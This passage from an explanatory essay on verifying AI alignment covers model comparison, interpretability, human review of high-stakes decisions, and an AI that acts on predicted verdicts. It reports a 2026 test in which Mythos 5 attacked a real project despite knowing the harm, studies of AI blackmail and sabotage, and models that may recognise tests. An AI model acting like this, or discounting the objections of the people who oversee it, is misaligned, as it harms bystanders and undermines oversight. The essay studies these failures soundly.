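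Another check is to train several AI systems in different ways and see where they agree. For example, one could learn from people's choices, another from their explanations and a third from deliberated verdicts. *Population Fidelity* (2026) describes earlier research in which the demographic groups that models favoured varied arbitrarily between models and topics. Comparing models should reveal many biases of this kind. It wouldn't reveal faults that all the models share, and many models produce too little variety when they simulate opinions.

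Developers can also examine a model's internal workings, an approach called interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an example from Anthropic. In existing tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. This could have meant that the model was better behaved or that it recognised the tests. To help find out which, Jack Lindsey's team changed the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested.

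Such methods are improving but far from complete. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the concepts inside the same AI and got different results, and that using these maps to detect lies generally worked no better than simpler methods. More recently, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the units examined in one language model had a single main function. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this work important but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon.

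Even a complete map would answer only part of Bridgers's question. It might show whether an AI uses its prediction of the committee or searches for whatever will win approval, but it couldn't show whether the predicted committee has good values, because that isn't a fact about the AI's internals.

Finally, people can review the few cases where a mistake would matter most. Their objections can reveal values that the AI missed, as with the AI-drafted constitution that Bridgers described. Reviewing individual decisions takes less work than writing down everyone's values in advance, and the reviewers can ask questions.

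The cases people review need careful selection. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions a week and 2% are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain one mistake on average. Choosing the decisions with the highest stakes, or those on which different models disagree, should find more of the serious ones. People should still review some at random, since an AI that is confidently wrong won't flag its own mistakes. If a decision is too complicated for the reviewers to understand, their approval is weak evidence that it was right.

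### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Language models have already learned a lot about human values. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso as saying that models trained on human text now understand these values "fairly innately". In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever do so. But a model can predict that people would object to an action and still take it.

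*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) describes a serious example from a July 2026 cybersecurity test, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by real people who had nothing to do with the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, says this caused no real-world harm.

The technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes replaying the situation in simulations. The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Clearly stating that the target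 was a real person unconnected with the test didn't make attacks less frequent.

The model often wrote in its reasoning that the people were simulated, but a factual mistake may not explain its attacks, because it could give the right answer when someone asked and it often attacked anyway. If it had been predicting a review committee's verdict, it might have predicted a "no" just as accurately and still gone ahead.

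The problem was worst in Mythos 5, though Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. Kumari's article, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The original test ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general-release models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Bridgers had this uncertainty in mind when warning that a system might behave differently once in use.

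Training can narrow the gap between what a model knows and how it acts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced the model's misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

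Training directly on cases like the test improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Developers who train this way may therefore make their test unreliable and end up with a model that only appears safer. Another kind of training used examples in which the user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. It worked as well with far less data, and the resulting model also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour.

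These experiments suggest that teaching an AI the reasons behind good behaviour can change what it does, including in situations unlike its training. But after training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. So a model can learn to describe a character's values without fully taking them on. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference.

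Kutasov and colleagues say their methods are only part of a solution. They don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable, and their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic on its own. In the podcast *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (April 2026), Lindsey discusses how models trained to play one character can slip into others.

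Steiner's plan avoids this problem only if the predicted verdict controls the AI's decisions. Steiner imagined the verdict as part of the logical structure of the AI's decision-making, but developers currently shape a model's behaviour mainly through examples and rewards. They can train a model to consult a committee's predicted verdict, but then have to find out whether it still does so when the verdict conflicts with its task.

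### Acting without asking

If an unconscious patient needs urgent surgery, a doctor may act on a prediction of what the patient would want. If the patient is awake, the doctor has to ask, even if the answer is almost certain. The prediction could be equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy can't be what permits the doctor to act on it.

An AI that has to act within seconds can reasonably rely on a predicted verdict in the same way, provided that people can review the decision later. The hospital has months to change its appointment rule, so it has little reason to skip the vote. Many cases fall in between, because people could answer any one question but not 10,000 a week. They could instead decide which kinds of decision to leave to predictions, and withdraw that permission if they dislike the results.

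A real committee can also do more than return a verdict. Its members can ask for more information, or suggest that the hospital phone patients before removing them from the queue. They can explain their decision to the patients who lose out, and the hospital can replace them if they decide badly. An extremely good model might predict all of this, but it couldn't take responsibility for the decision.

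Relying on predictions isn't always paternalistic. An AI that drops a proposal because it predicts a committee would reject it has taken people's disagreement seriously. The problem arises when the AI predicts that people will agree and they don't. It could stop, treating their objection as evidence that its prediction was wrong, or it could decide that they are confused and that its model represents their values better than they do.

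Robust learning makes this second response more likely, because it deliberately lets an AI discount some of what people say and do. An AI that has learned not to count a smoker's craving as one of their values might also discount the smoker's complaint about losing their cigarettes. Sometimes the smoker would want this, especially if they had asked for help in advance. Without such a request, the AI would be using its own account of the smoker's values to dismiss the only person who could correct it.
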